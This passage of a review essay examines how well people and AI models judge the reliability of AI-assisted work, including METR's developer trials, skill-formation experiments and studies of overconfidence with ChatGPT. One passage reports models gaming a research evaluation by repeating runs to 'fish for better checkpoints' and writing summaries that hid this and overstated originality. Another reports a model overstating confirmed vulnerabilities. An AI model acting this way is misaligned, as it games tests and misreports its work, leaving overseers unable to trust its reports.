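Users can also ask the tool how sure it is. *Do Code Models Suffer from the Dunning-Kruger Effect?* (2025) tested six AI models on multiple-choice questions about 37 programming languages and asked them to state their confidence. Weaker models were more overconfident than stronger ones, and overconfidence was greatest in languages where the models did badly, typically rare ones such as COBOL and Prolog. In common languages such as Python, the models' confidence was closer to their accuracy and sometimes too low.

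The comparison with human psychology adds little, since a model that states much the same confidence everywhere will look most overconfident where it is least accurate. The correlations in the paper's tables are hard to interpret because they use the gap between two measures of confidence instead of the gap between confidence and accuracy. The basic pattern still matters to users, because a model's stated confidence is least reliable in rare languages, where a user probably has the fewest other ways to check.

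In *An Empirical Study of Security Calibration in Large Language Models for Code*, Siddiq, Rahman and Santos (2026) collected 36,000 pieces of code from three models and asked each model how likely its own code was to work and to be secure. The models were often overconfident, and their calibration was worse for whether the code worked than for whether it was secure. Part of the overconfidence about security may come from the scoring. The researchers told the models to assume that the code worked when judging its security, but counted any code that didn't work as insecure.

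Siddiq and colleagues use the term "False Trust" for cases where a model states at least 80 per cent confidence in code that is insecure. No users took part in the study, so despite the term, it did not measure what users believed. A high stated confidence can mislead users only if they see it and believe it.

Coding agents often finish with a written summary, which can mislead by leaving things out. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test by the research group Epoch AI in which two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, tried to invent a better method of training AI models. Sol's method achieved 15 per cent of the gain from a recent human method, and Fable's produced no real improvement. Both models repeated near-identical training runs, which made a good score by chance more likely. Fable's write-up mentioned the repeats only in passing, and Sol's didn't mention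 them at all.

Both write-ups also made the methods sound more original than they were. Owen and Bye say the write-ups "weren't directly untrue" but left out how little the methods did or how much they owed to existing work. The researchers found the problems by reviewing the submissions and the models' transcripts, in which Fable wrote that it was repeating runs "purely to fish for better checkpoints". The case shows that a more capable model won't necessarily report its work honestly, but it was one difficult research task, so we can't infer from it how often a summary of a student's web page would mislead.

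Tools can also overstate the faults they find. *Vibe Coding* mentions that in May 2026 Anthropic's Mythos model reported five "confirmed" vulnerabilities in curl, a widely used program for transferring data. When curl's maintainers reviewed the reports, they confirmed only one.

Asking a tool to look for faults may still be more useful than accepting its first answer. In *Broken by Default* (2026), models reviewed 89 pieces of their own code that a formal proof had shown to be vulnerable, and flagged 70. Since all 89 were vulnerable, the result doesn't show how often the models would wrongly flag secure code.

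### The same user with a better tool

A user's calibration can change when the tool's accuracy changes, even if the user's confidence stays the same. Someone who is always 90 per cent confident that generated code is right would be overconfident with a tool that is right 60 per cent of the time, but slightly underconfident with one that is right 95 per cent of the time.

| | Tool right 60% of the time | Tool right 95% of the time |
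|---|---|---|
| User's confidence | 90% | 90% |
| Bias | +30 points | −5 points |
| Brier score | 0.33 | 0.05 |
| AUC | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The user is badly overconfident with the first tool, but slightly underconfident with the second, where they also have an excellent Brier score. They are no better at telling correct code from incorrect code with the second tool. Their AUC is 0.5 with both because they give every piece of code the same rating. An experiment from 2022 that found overtrust and one from 2026 that found none could therefore both be accurate, even if their participants were equally unable to tell when code was wrong.

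Better models can therefore reduce overtrust without teaching anyone to spot errors. The errors that remain may also be harder to find. Imagine that programmers judged 100 pieces of code from each tool as well as Kaufman's participants judged assertions, rejecting 49 per cent of the wrong ones and 26 per cent of the right ones:

| Out of 100 pieces of code | Tool right 60% of the time | Tool right 95% of the time |
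|---|---|---|
| Wrong | 40 | 5 |
| Wrong but accepted | 20 | 3 |
| Right but rejected | 16 | 25 |
| Share of rejected pieces that were really wrong | 56% | 9% |

More than half of the programmers' suspicions are correct with the weaker tool, but only about one in eleven is correct with the better one. Programmers might reasonably respond by checking less, and would then miss some of the few remaining errors. Pădurean and colleagues planted bugs for a similar reason. Models now solve many introductory exercises correctly, so students have little incentive to inspect the code. The remaining errors may also be subtler, such as a broken domain convention rather than a crash, though none of these studies compared the same users with a weaker and a stronger tool.

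Rare errors can be harder to catch and still do less harm in total. Even if users of the better tool stopped checking, they would accept five wrong pieces in every 100, compared with 20 for careful users of the weaker one. But if they also generated more than four times as much code, they would accept more wrong pieces in total. Some developers now run several coding agents at once. In an experiment with 16 of them, Long, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *ParallelPilot*, found that a tool for supervising agents raised their completion rate on short coding tasks by 63 per cent but did not significantly increase their sense of control. They also cite estimates that agents write 140 to 200 lines of code a minute, while a focused person reads 20 to 40.

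A better tool does not correct people's beliefs about their own ability. Suppose the user in the example expects to solve 70 per cent of similar problems alone but would solve only 40 per cent. They are overconfident by 30 percentage points with either tool. The better tool may even make this error last longer, because fewer broken programs expose it.

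## Do experienced programmers judge themselves better?

Experienced programmers have seen far more code fail than beginners have, and each failure was a chance to learn how far to trust their own judgement. But most of that practice was with code they wrote by hand. It may have taught them to estimate how long they take to fix a bug alone, but not how long they take with an AI tool or how well they understand a generated function they accepted. Expertise could therefore improve one of the four judgements and leave another no better than a beginner's.

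The best evidence is about how much the tool helped.

### Sixteen developers and 246 tasks

In early 2025, METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, ran a randomised trial with 16 experienced open-source developers. The developers had contributed to their projects for about five years on average. The projects were well known and averaged over a million lines of code.

In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025), each developer first listed real tasks the project needed, such as bug fixes and new features. They forecast how long each task would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then decided whether they could use AI on that task. They did the work, made any changes a reviewer asked for, and recorded the total time.

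On the AI tasks, developers could choose any tool, or none if they thought AI wouldn't help. Most used Cursor Pro, a code editor with a built-in AI agent, and the models Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet. They finished 136 tasks where AI was allowed and 110 where it was not. After the study, they estimated how much time AI had saved them.

| | Effect of AI on time | A task that takes 100 minutes without AI |
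|---|---|---|
| Forecast before the work | 24% less | 76 minutes |
| Estimate after the study | 20% less | 80 minutes |
| Measured | 19% more | 119 minutes |

The developers' forecast was wrong by 43 percentage points, and after about 30 hours of work each, their estimate was still wrong by 39. The true effect could plausibly be anywhere from 2 to 39 per cent more time, but even 2 per cent more would be 26 points from their forecast of 24 per cent less. Economists and machine-learning experts who read a description of the study did worse than the developers, forecasting savings of 39 and 38 per cent respectively.

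The developers recorded their own times, but bias in those records is more likely to have hidden a slowdown than exaggerated it, because people who believed that AI was saving them time would be more likely to under-report their time with it. On the tasks with usable screen recordings, the slowdown was 25 per cent by the length of the recordings and 24 per cent by the developers' records.

Lack of practice with Cursor doesn't obviously explain the slowdown either, although fewer than half of the developers had used it before. The slowdown did not shrink noticeably over the first 50 hours of use. The only developer initially thought to have more than 50 hours seemed to work about 25 per cent faster with AI, but a second developer later told the researchers that they had over 100 hours. With both developers included, the speedup is roughly zero.

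### The developers knew how long they needed alone

Almost all of the error was in the forecasts for work with AI. Becker and colleagues report an average of 2.0 hours per task and a raw difference of 34 per cent between the two sets of tasks, which implies averages of roughly 101 minutes without AI and 135 minutes with it.

| | Average forecast | Actual average, roughly |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks without AI | 106 minutes | 101 minutes |
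| Tasks with AI | 87 minutes | 135 minutes |

(The raw difference is larger than 19 per cent because the AI tasks happened to be slightly harder, which the main estimate corrects for.)

A few long tasks could move these averages, but the developers seem to have known quite well how long they would need on their own. Expertise plausibly improves this kind of judgement about unaided competence, since someone who has fixed hundreds of bugs in one project has had hundreds of chances to learn how long a fix takes. Developers don't get the same feedback about AI, because once they have finished a task with it, they can't do that task for the first time without it.

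The developers did not especially trust the code, either. According to Becker and colleagues, they accepted fewer than 44 per cent of Cursor's suggestions, three-quarters said they read every line of AI-written code, and all of them said they had to modify it. They knew the projects extremely well, so they were in a good position to spot faults in the code.

The METR developers often saw the tool fail but still thought it had saved them time. One spent at least an hour trying to solve a problem with AI before undoing everything and writing the code by hand.

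The screen recordings suggest one reason. With AI, the developers spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking things up, and a larger share prompting, waiting, reviewing output and doing nothing visible on the screen. If people judge time partly by effort, they may underestimate how long easier work takes. But the developers disagreed about whether AI made the work easier, and the trial did not test this explanation.

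After the study, 69 per cent of the developers kept using Cursor. Someone might reasonably prefer two easy hours with it to an hour and forty minutes of hard work without it, but would be mistaken to think that the easy work took less time.

Overestimating the tool may also have caused some of the slowdown. The developers could stop using AI on any task, so they should have lost little time to a tool that slowed them down. Becker and colleagues suggest that they kept using it because they thought it was helping. In Nelson and Narens's terms, poor monitoring would have led to poor control.

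### Did they know where AI would help?

Developers could overestimate how much AI would help with every task and still correctly predict which tasks it would help with most.

The developers' forecasts of task times correlated with the actual times at 0.64 for tasks with AI and 0.59 for tasks without it, so they could tell long tasks from short ones. To see whether they also knew where AI would help, Becker and colleagues grouped the tasks by how much time the developers had expected AI to save. The larger the expected saving, the smaller the slowdown. AI did not slow the developers down on tasks where they had expected it to save at least a third of the time.

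The developers were therefore probably too optimistic even about the tasks best suited to AI, but their forecasts were still useful. A developer who used AI only on the tasks with the largest forecast savings might have avoided most of the slowdown. However, the groups are small, and the researchers warn against relying heavily on any one such comparison.

AI also slowed the developers more on types of task they knew well. One developer who had never worked with Git hooks (scripts that run automatically when someone saves changes to a project) thought AI had saved three hours on a task involving them. That is another self-estimate, but the pattern is plausible because an expert has less to gain from help.

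### Why the newer results are hard to read

These results come from tools available in early 2025. METR began a second trial in August 2025, when developers were adopting more capable coding agents such as Claude Code and Codex. It collected data on more than 800 tasks from 57 developers, ten of whom had taken part in the first trial.

| | Effect of AI on time | Plausible range |
|---|---|---|
| First trial | 19% more | 2% more to 39% more |
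| Second trial, returning developers | 18% less | 38% less to 9% more |
| Second trial, new developers | 4% less | 15% less to 9% more |

METR (2026) considers the new estimates unreliable. More developers refused to take part because they did not want to do half their work without AI. Among participants, 30 to 50 per cent said they had held back some tasks for the same reason. One avoided submitting tasks that AI could finish in two hours but would take 20 hours by hand. Another completed none of the tasks that had to be done without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably put some people off. Developers also found it hard to record their time when they worked on something else while an agent was running.

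METR thinks developers were probably faster with AI by early 2026 than a year earlier, and that AI probably saved them more time than the trial measured. It considers the data very weak evidence of how much more.

Part of METR's reasoning depends on the developers' judgement. Leaving out certain tasks makes AI look less useful only if the developers were right that AI would have helped more with those tasks. The first trial gives some reason to believe them, and one commentator's reanalysis of the second trial's data gives a weaker one. In that reanalysis, AI saved an estimated 12 per cent of the time on tasks where developers had forecast a saving of at least an hour, and 5 per cent on the rest.

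This is one person's estimate, with no margin of error, and the commentator chose the one-hour cut-off partly because it produced a larger difference. AI can't save an hour on a task that takes 40 minutes, so the difference may also reflect task length. Still, both trials suggest developers had some idea where AI would help.

The update doesn't give an average forecast for the second trial, so we can't tell whether developers were still too optimistic. If the returning developers still expected to save 24 per cent, their error would have fallen from 43 percentage points to 6 only because the tools had improved.

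### Feeling productive

As experiments become harder to run, researchers may rely more on surveys. In early 2026, METR surveyed 349 technical workers, including 87 software engineers, who had been programming for 12 years on average. The median respondent said AI made them three times as fast. The median answers to three questions about how much more valuable their work had become were lower, between 1.4 and 2 times. Speed and value can differ because people use AI for tasks they would otherwise have skipped. For example, a researcher may quickly build an interactive dashboard that would have taken far longer by hand but doesn't matter much to the project.

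METR published the survey in May 2026 with several reasons to doubt the size of these gains:

- Its own staff reported smaller gains in value than any other group. They may have been more realistic because they knew about the first trial, though they could also have over-corrected or had different work.
- It looked closely at seven people who had reported gains in value of at least ten times. It could see public work from two of them, and was confident that both had overstated the gain.
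- Only about 2 per cent of the people it emailed replied, so the respondents may be unusual.

Respondents' answers to different questions were fairly consistent, but consistent answers can still be wrong. They also estimated that AI had made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025, when METR's first trial was measuring a slowdown. Both results could be right, because they come from different people and value isn't the same as speed. METR still thinks average gains as large as the reported ones are possible.

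In an earlier study, from 2022, GitHub researchers found that developers felt more productive when they accepted a larger share of Copilot's suggestions. The share they accepted predicted this feeling better than the amount of accepted code that lasted. Developers may therefore have judged their productivity partly by the act of accepting suggestions, much as learners can judge their progress by how easy a practice session feels.

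More recent surveys are similarly positive. In *Evolving with AI* (2026), 82 per cent of the developers surveyed said that AI tools had increased their productivity. Logs showed that AI users were typing more each month, but this is weak support because people can type more without getting more done. In *Fragmented Markers, Mixed Results* (2026), Wittig, Mailach and Siegmund reviewed research on AI assistants and productivity and found that perceived effects were positive more often than objective or statistically tested ones. This fits with developers overestimating the benefit, but the review mostly compares results from different studies, so it can't show that any particular group was wrong.

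People can also underestimate the benefit. *Quantifying the Expectation-Realisation Gap for Agentic AI Systems* (2026) contrasts METR's first trial with an earlier one in which freelance developers wrote a simple web server. Those with Copilot finished 56 per cent faster but estimated their gain at about 35 per cent. The task suited AI well because it was small and self-contained, and developers could see the tests their program had to pass. Developers reported a moderate gain in both trials, even though AI slowed them down in METR's and sped them up greatly in the earlier one, so such estimates can't be corrected by a fixed amount.

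### Learning a new library

None of this shows whether developers understood their code. A developer who thinks AI saved 20 minutes when it added 20 may still understand every line. The METR developers probably understood theirs, since they knew their projects well and mostly read the code they accepted, but nobody tested their understanding.

To judge how much time AI saved, people have to imagine how the task would have gone without it. Judging their own understanding instead requires them to notice gaps in what they know, and they can easily miss a gap until they are asked about it. Someone who timed their own tasks, randomly choosing which ones to do with AI, could correct their estimate of the time saved and still misjudge how well they understand the code.

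Shen and Tamkin found in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (2026) that AI had a large effect on understanding but little on speed. They gave 52 programmers two short tasks using Trio, a Python library for programs that do several things at once, which none of them had used before. The programmers had to print each passing second while other functions ran, then retrieve records and handle any that were missing.

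Half of the programmers could use a chat assistant built on GPT-4o, which could see their code and write the whole solution if asked. All the programmers could search the web and had up to 35 minutes. They knew that a quiz would follow, but were told to work as fast as possible. Nobody could use AI for the quiz, which had 14 questions about the ideas behind Trio, what pieces of code do, and how to find errors in them.

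Twenty-nine of the 52 programmers had been coding for at least seven years, and only four had been coding for three years or less. But Anthropic, which makes Claude and employs Tamkin, describes them as "mostly junior" in its summary of the study.

| | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Average quiz score | 50% | 67% |
| Average time | About 23 minutes | About 25 minutes |
| Finished both tasks | 26 of 26 | 22 of 26 |
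| Median number of errors encountered | 1 | 3 |

The difference in quiz scores was 0.74 standard deviations, which is fairly large and unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.01). The difference in time could easily be due to chance. The paper also gives the quiz difference as 4.15 points out of 27, which is closer to 15 percentage points than 17.

The AI group scored lower at every level of experience, so experienced programmers also learned less with AI, though the least experienced group had only four people. The gap was largest on questions about finding errors. Shen and Tamkin suggest that the programmers without AI learned more about errors because they ran into more of them and had to fix them. The student missed this step with the generated Java loop. The experiment did not vary the number of errors separately, so it can't confirm this explanation.

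How people used AI seemed to matter a great deal. Shen and Tamkin watched the recordings and identified six patterns:

| How participants used AI | People | Average time | Quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had AI write the code and pasted it in | 4 | 19.5 minutes | 39% |
| Began with questions, then had AI write everything | 4 | 22 minutes | 35% |
| Repeatedly asked AI to fix or check the code | 4 | 31 minutes | 24% |
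| Had AI write the code, then asked about it | 2 | 24 minutes | 86% |
| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 24 minutes | 68% |
| Asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves | 7 | 22 minutes | 65% |

The groups are tiny. People also chose how to use the assistant, so those in the last three rows may have been more interested in Trio or better at learning. Even the largest group, who asked only about concepts, scored about the same as people without AI. The table therefore suggests ways to use AI without learning less, but gives little evidence that AI improved learning. Typing the AI's code instead of pasting it made no notable difference to quiz scores.

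### Experts who are partly novices again

An expert's knowledge covers only part of what a new library requires. This short program uses Trio to fetch two days of data at once:

```python
async with trio.open_nursery() as nursery:
    nursery.start_soon(fetch, "Monday")
    nursery.start_soon(fetch, "Tuesday")
print("finished")
```

An experienced Python programmer who has never used Trio can probably guess that the two middle lines start fetching Monday's and Tuesday's data. But they might not know that the program waits at the end of the indented block until both fetches are done, so "finished" can't appear before then. They might also expect `start_soon` to return the data, but it doesn't, so the data will be lost unless `fetch` stores it somewhere.

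A programmer who is an expert in Python but new to Trio may not notice where their expertise ends, because familiar syntax makes the whole program easy to read, including the parts that depend on unfamiliar rules. In Shen and Tamkin's study, 38 of the 52 programmers had used asyncio, Python's standard library for similar work. One of the AI users wrote afterwards that Trio seemed to resemble other libraries, which they now realised they knew less well than they had thought. They were surprised to have "picked up nothing" deeper about `start_soon`.

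Developers may be especially likely to use AI on unfamiliar tasks. The METR trial suggests that AI helps more with these tasks, where developers also have the most to learn.

### What the programmers said they had learned

Shen and Tamkin measured competence, and their only evidence on calibration is how participants rated their own learning on a 7-point scale after the quiz. The AI group had learned less and gave lower ratings on average, so they seem to have known they learned less, as in the tic-tac-toe experiment. We can't tell whether their ratings fell by the right amount, because the study doesn't report participants' predictions or estimates of their quiz scores.

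However, both groups reported finding the quiz about equally difficult, even though the AI group did much worse. If the AI users had fully noticed how little they knew, we might expect them to have found it harder.

The AI users also rated themselves after the quiz, which may have shown them what they had missed, so we can't tell from their ratings what they believed when they finished coding. Of the nine who left comments, about half expressed regret at not having gone deeper. One said they had become "lazy", and another said they still had "a lot of gaps" in their understanding. Developers at work would usually move on to the next task without a quiz to reveal such gaps.

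Oertel and colleagues asked at a more useful time, before participants knew they would be searching for errors. The participants, some of them professional developers, rated how well they understood each method on a 5-point scale. Each extra point was associated with about 20 per cent less time per error found.

Still, 18 of the 33 people with usable ratings gave the same rating to the code they had written and the code they had produced with the chat model. Twelve rated their own code higher, and three rated the generated code higher. On average, participants found more errors in the code they had written, so some of the 18 probably missed a real difference. But 24 people had given their own code the top rating, which left little room on the scale to show a difference. When the researchers asked about generated code in general in the final interview, everyone agreed that they understood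 it less well than their own. They may have agreed more readily because they had just searched for errors and learned the purpose of the study.

### Do years of experience help?

Knowledge does help people understand generated code. Balepur and colleagues found that students who knew more about web programming beforehand scored higher on questions about their own code, even when an agent had written it. Among students who used an agent, those who knew more did not produce more accurate games, so you couldn't tell from the finished games who understood the code better.

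Even experienced developers can end up with working code they can't explain. *Beyond the Prompt* (Qiao, Haque and Hundhausen, 2026) studied ten who used Copilot to add features to an unfamiliar application. It compared each developer's test results with how well they could explain the solution afterwards. The two measures agreed for eight of the ten. Of the other two, one passed most of the tests but could not explain the solution, and one passed few but explained it well. The sample is too small to show how common either case is, and the comparison doesn't show whether the developers knew how well they understood their solutions.

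Years of work may also be a poor measure of expertise. In the experiment by Oertel and colleagues, participants who rated their programming skill one point higher took about 37 per cent less time for each error they found. Among people with similar self-rated skill, each extra year of professional experience went with about 5 per cent more time. Self-rated skill was therefore a better guide to performance than years of experience. But the analysis covers how fast participants found errors, not how accurately they judged their own understanding. To compare beginners and experts on that, researchers would have to ask both groups to predict how many errors they would find.

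## Does the same gap appear with generated answers outside programming?

Few of the programming studies had people predict or estimate their scores, so few can show how far people's confidence was from their actual performance. Researchers who study logic problems, school mathematics and general knowledge have asked for such estimates more often. Their results can't replace the missing studies of code, because a multiple-choice answer is much simpler than a program, but they can help show whether people who get their answers from AI misjudge themselves more than other people do.

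### Twenty logic problems with ChatGPT

The most direct evidence comes from two studies by Fernandes and colleagues, published in *Computers in Human Behavior* in 2026. In Study 1, 246 people in the United States answered 20 multiple-choice questions from the Law School Admission Test. For one question, they read a short argument about lie detectors and had to identify what its author implies.

Each question appeared on the screen beside ChatGPT, running GPT-4o. Participants had to send ChatGPT at least one message about every question. After each answer they rated their confidence on a slider from "unsure" to "certain", and at the end they estimated how many of the 20 questions they had got right.

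On average they scored 13.0 and estimated 16.5, an overestimate of 3.5 questions, which the researchers round to four. They did better than the 3,543 people who answered the same questions without AI in a 2021 study by Jansen and colleagues (an average of 9.5), but slightly worse than ChatGPT on its own (13.7).

They were also poor at telling their right answers from their wrong ones. Average confidence was 82 out of 100 for right answers and 77 for wrong ones, and the average AUC was 0.62. For 36 of the 246 people, confidence did not predict which answers were right.

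Most participants seem to have left the reasoning to ChatGPT. About three-quarters of their nearly 12,000 messages were more or less copies of the question. When the researchers asked how they had used ChatGPT, 59 per cent described relying on it heavily.

### People without AI were just as overconfident

Study 1 had no group of its own that worked without AI, so it can't show whether ChatGPT caused the overconfidence. In Study 2, 245 people used ChatGPT and 207 worked alone. The researchers also promised extra pay for accurate estimates, in case people in Study 1 hadn't tried to judge themselves well.

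| | With ChatGPT | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Average score (of 20) | 13.3 | 9.7 |
| Average estimate | 17.1 | 13.6 |
| Bias | +3.8 | +3.9 |
| Confidence in right answers (of 100) | 86 | 78 |
| Confidence in wrong answers (of 100) | 83 | 73 |
| AUC | 0.62 | 0.61 |

The two columns show almost no difference in bias or discrimination, so AI had almost no effect on either. People with ChatGPT scored 3.6 points higher than people without it, and their estimates were also higher, by 3.5 points. Both groups overestimated their scores by almost a fifth of the test.

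Judging by the confidence ratings, ChatGPT users seem to have overestimated their accuracy slightly less than the others did. Their confidence averaged roughly 85 across all answers, and 67 per cent of their answers were right. Participants without AI had an average confidence of roughly 75 and got 49 per cent right. The confidence slider isn't quite a probability scale, but treating it as one gives an overconfidence of about 18 percentage points with ChatGPT and 27 without it.

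Uneven exclusions weaken the comparison. The researchers recruited 250 people for each group, then excluded 48 in total, mostly for finishing too quickly, and 43 of the 48 came from the group without AI. This could have changed that group's average bias, though it's hard to say in which direction. The equal AUCs should also be interpreted cautiously, because discrimination depends partly on how well people do the task, and the ChatGPT users did better.

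Even so, Study 2 does not support the idea that AI made people more overconfident on these questions, though summaries of the research usually suggest otherwise. Aalto University's news item about the two studies, *AI use makes us overestimate our cognitive performance*, does not mention that people without AI overestimated themselves just as much in Study 2. The paper also describes AI use as leading to overestimation. Its best evidence is a statistical model in which the bias in Study 1 was about twice that of the 2021 sample. That difference did not reappear in Study 2, where the researchers recruited both groups themselves.

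*Beyond the Steeper Curve* goes further and argues that AI pulls people's confidence away from their competence. A chart in the paper shows the gap between estimates and scores widening with AI, but its values are illustrative rather than measured, and the gap did not widen in Study 2.

### Whose ability were people judging?

The question at the end of the test began with the words "Using the AI", so people were estimating their joint score with ChatGPT. Since most of them largely passed on ChatGPT's answers, their estimates must have depended heavily on what they thought of ChatGPT. Someone could overestimate the joint score because they trusted ChatGPT too much, even if they were quite realistic about their own logical ability.

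In Study 1, Fernandes and colleagues also asked people how many questions they could solve without AI, and how many ChatGPT could solve on its own. They asked both before and after the test:

| | Estimate before | Estimate after | Actual average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person using ChatGPT | 16.0 | 16.5 | 13.0 |
| Person without AI | 11.6 | 11.6 | 9.5 (2021 sample) |
| ChatGPT on its own | 16.5 | 17.7 | 13.7 |

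People overestimated ChatGPT by at least as much as they overestimated the joint score, so overtrust could explain the whole error. (The figures for ChatGPT are a little uncertain. Their spread is so wide that a few people must have given impossible answers above 20.)

On average, answering 20 questions with ChatGPT did not change people's view of what they could have done alone. In the internet-search studies, people rated their own knowledge more highly after searching. The ChatGPT result is only weak evidence against a similar effect, because nobody answered the same before-and-after questions without using ChatGPT. People may have found the test harder than they expected, which would lower their view of their own ability, and ChatGPT's help may have raised it again.

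The estimates also give a rough idea of whether people knew how much the tool had helped. After the test, they thought ChatGPT had added 4.9 points to their score. Their average was 3.5 points higher than the 2021 sample's. They probably overestimated the benefit, as the METR developers did, but they were at least right that there was one.

Participants had to send ChatGPT a message for every question, which limits how far these results apply. Outside an experiment, people can do the easy questions themselves and ask AI about the rest, but they need some self-knowledge to choose well. Participants didn't have that choice. Even those who had already worked out an answer had to consult ChatGPT, which might have made them doubt a correct answer or become surer of a wrong one.

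### Did the Dunning-Kruger effect disappear?

In 1999, Justin Kruger and David Dunning reported that people who did worst on tests of logic, grammar and humour overestimated themselves most, while the best performers slightly underestimated themselves. They explained this pattern, now called the Dunning-Kruger effect, by arguing that people need much the same skills to recognise a good answer as to produce one. Weak performers therefore make more mistakes and are worse at noticing them.

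Critics argue that the pattern can appear even if weak performers judge their own ability as well as anyone else does, an objection for which Fernandes and colleagues cite Gignac and Zajenkowski (2020). Part of the objection concerns regression to the mean, the tendency of people with extreme results to be closer to average when measured again. Suppose two people would each get 10 questions out of 20 right on a typical day, and both guess that they got 13. One has an unlucky day and scores 7, and the other has a lucky day and scores 13. A researcher who sorts them by score will find that the weaker performer overestimated by six and the stronger one was exactly right, although the two have the same skill and self-knowledge.

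The other part is that most people think they are better than average. If nearly everyone gives a fairly high estimate, those with the lowest scores will overestimate themselves the most. On this view, a bias that everyone shares and some luck in the scores explain the pattern, without assuming that weak performers are especially blind to their own ability. Defenders of the effect point to large replications, including the 2021 study by Jansen and colleagues.

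To deal with the objection, Fernandes and colleagues used a statistical model that treats skill as something a test score measures imperfectly:

chance of a right answer = Φ(skill)

estimated chance = Φ((skill + bias) / noise)

Φ is a standard function that turns any number into a probability, such as −1 into 16 per cent, 0 into 50 per cent and 1 into 84 per cent. Bias is the overestimation that everyone in the group shares. Noise above 1 means that people's estimates follow their skill less closely than they should. The researchers counted a pattern as a Dunning-Kruger effect only if bias was above 0 and noise was above 1.

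With a bias of 0.75 and noise of 1, someone who gets 16 per cent of questions right expects to get 40 per cent, and someone who gets 84 per cent right expects 96 per cent. The weaker person overestimates by 24 points, and the stronger by only 12 because they have less room to overestimate. Raising the noise to 1.53, the model's estimate for people without AI in Study 2, changes their expectations to 44 and 87 per cent, so the weaker person overestimates by 28 points and the stronger by only 3.

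For people using ChatGPT, the noise was 1.01 in Study 1 and 1.13 in Study 2, and neither figure was clearly different from 1. This is the sense in which the effect disappeared. It is still visible in the ordinary averages from Study 1, where participants with the lowest scores overestimated themselves most:

| Participants by score | Number | Average score | Average estimate | Bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
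| Lowest group | 110 | 10.8 | 15.3 | +4.5 |
| Second group | 59 | 14 | 17.4 | +3.4 |
| Third group | 55 | 15 | 17.4 | +2.4 |
| Highest group | 22 | 16 | 17.7 | +1.7 |

In the model, a bias shared by everyone is enough to produce this remaining pattern. This reading is reasonable, but the result does not mean that weak reasoners became better at judging themselves when they had ChatGPT.

One reason is that the scores are no longer a good measure of the participants' own skill. More than half of the participants scored 14, 15 or 16, close to ChatGPT's own average, and nobody scored higher. Someone in the lowest group may be poor at logic, but may also have received a few bad answers from ChatGPT or overruled some good ones. Researchers would have to test people's logic without AI first to find out whether less skilled people are less aware of their errors when they use it. Fernandes and colleagues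 suggest that AI may have made people equally skilled but still unaware of how well they had done.

### Self-rated AI literacy

In both studies, ChatGPT users who rated their technical understanding of AI more highly overestimated their scores more, with a correlation of 0.21 in Study 1 and 0.20 in Study 2. They expected higher scores than users who rated themselves lower, but did not score higher. The ratings came from a 31-item questionnaire that also covered users' ability to appraise AI critically and their practical use of it.

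Robin Welsch, one of the researchers, overstated the link when telling Aalto University that "higher AI literacy brings more overconfidence". Technical understanding accounts for only about 4 per cent of the variation in overestimation. The other two parts of the questionnaire had weaker links with overestimation, most of them not significant.

More importantly, the questionnaire measured how much people thought they knew about AI. Some people rate themselves highly on everything, so they would report both good technical understanding and a good score. People also filled in the questionnaire after the test, so those who thought they had done well with ChatGPT may have rated their knowledge of AI more highly. The group without AI never answered the questionnaire. If the same correlation had appeared in that group, it would be unlikely to mean that knowing about AI makes people misjudge their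 work with it.

The Dunning-Kruger effect concerns skill at the task people are judging, and technical understanding of AI was unrelated to how well people did on the logic questions. The finding therefore does not fit the news item's description of it as a reversal of that effect. Testing what people actually know about AI would better show whether such knowledge helps.

### Predicting an exam without AI

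The logic studies mostly concern answers that people gave with AI available. For students, it often matters more whether they can judge how well they will do without it. *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) tested this with nearly 1,000 students at a high school in Turkey.

In each of four 90-minute mathematics sessions, a teacher gave a lesson, then students practised on problems and took an exam on very similar ones without any help. During practice, some students had only their textbook and notes. Others had one of two chatbots that used GPT-4. GPT Base worked like ordinary ChatGPT, while GPT Tutor had instructions from teachers to give hints instead of answers.

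Dolan (2026), in *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*, describes what the students believed as well as how they did:

| Compared with the textbook group | GPT Base | GPT Tutor |
|---|---|---|
| Practice score | 48% higher | 127% higher |
| Exam score | 17% lower | About the same |
| Students' own view | They had learned just as much | They had done significantly better |

(These are relative differences. If the textbook group had averaged 50 marks in the exam, the GPT Base group would have averaged about 41.)

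Both AI groups were therefore too optimistic compared with the textbook group. The GPT Base students had learned less than the textbook group and did not notice. The GPT Tutor students had learned about as much but thought they had done better. The hints seem to have prevented the loss in learning but not the overconfidence, as would be expected if students took their excellent practice scores as a sign of what they could do alone. Knowledge at Wharton's *Without Guardrails, Generative AI Can Harm Education* adds that even high-achieving students were too optimistic.

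These comparisons don't show how many marks anyone was wrong by, or that the textbook group was accurate. If those students had underestimated how much they had learned, the GPT Base students could have held the same belief and been about right. Still, this is better evidence that AI can make people overconfident than anything in the logic studies, because the difference in exam scores between people with and without AI wasn't reflected in how they judged themselves.

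The trial took place in autumn 2023, when chatbots were new to most students. GPT Base gave the correct answer only 51 per cent of the time, and most students asked it for answers and copied them. Some of the harm may have come from students copying mistakes that current models would rarely make in school mathematics. But a student who copies a correct solution still misses the practice, and has less reason to suspect a problem.

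### Does AI always reduce learning?

Other studies have found that AI can help or harm learning, depending partly on how people use it. In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (2026), undergraduates studied an unfamiliar topic and wrote an essay about it, with or without AI. Those with AI scored 0.27 standard deviations higher on a test they took without it, and were still ahead a week later. Their essays were no better at first, but the ones they wrote without AI a week later had improved in style and relevance. These later gains were larger among students who had used AI to explain concepts.

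In *The Impact of AI Usage and Informativeness on Skill Development*, Wu, Yao and colleagues (2026) gave people AI help on request while they practised logical reasoning. Heavier users developed weaker skills than comparable people who used it less. But people chose how much help to ask for, so those who were struggling may have asked for more.

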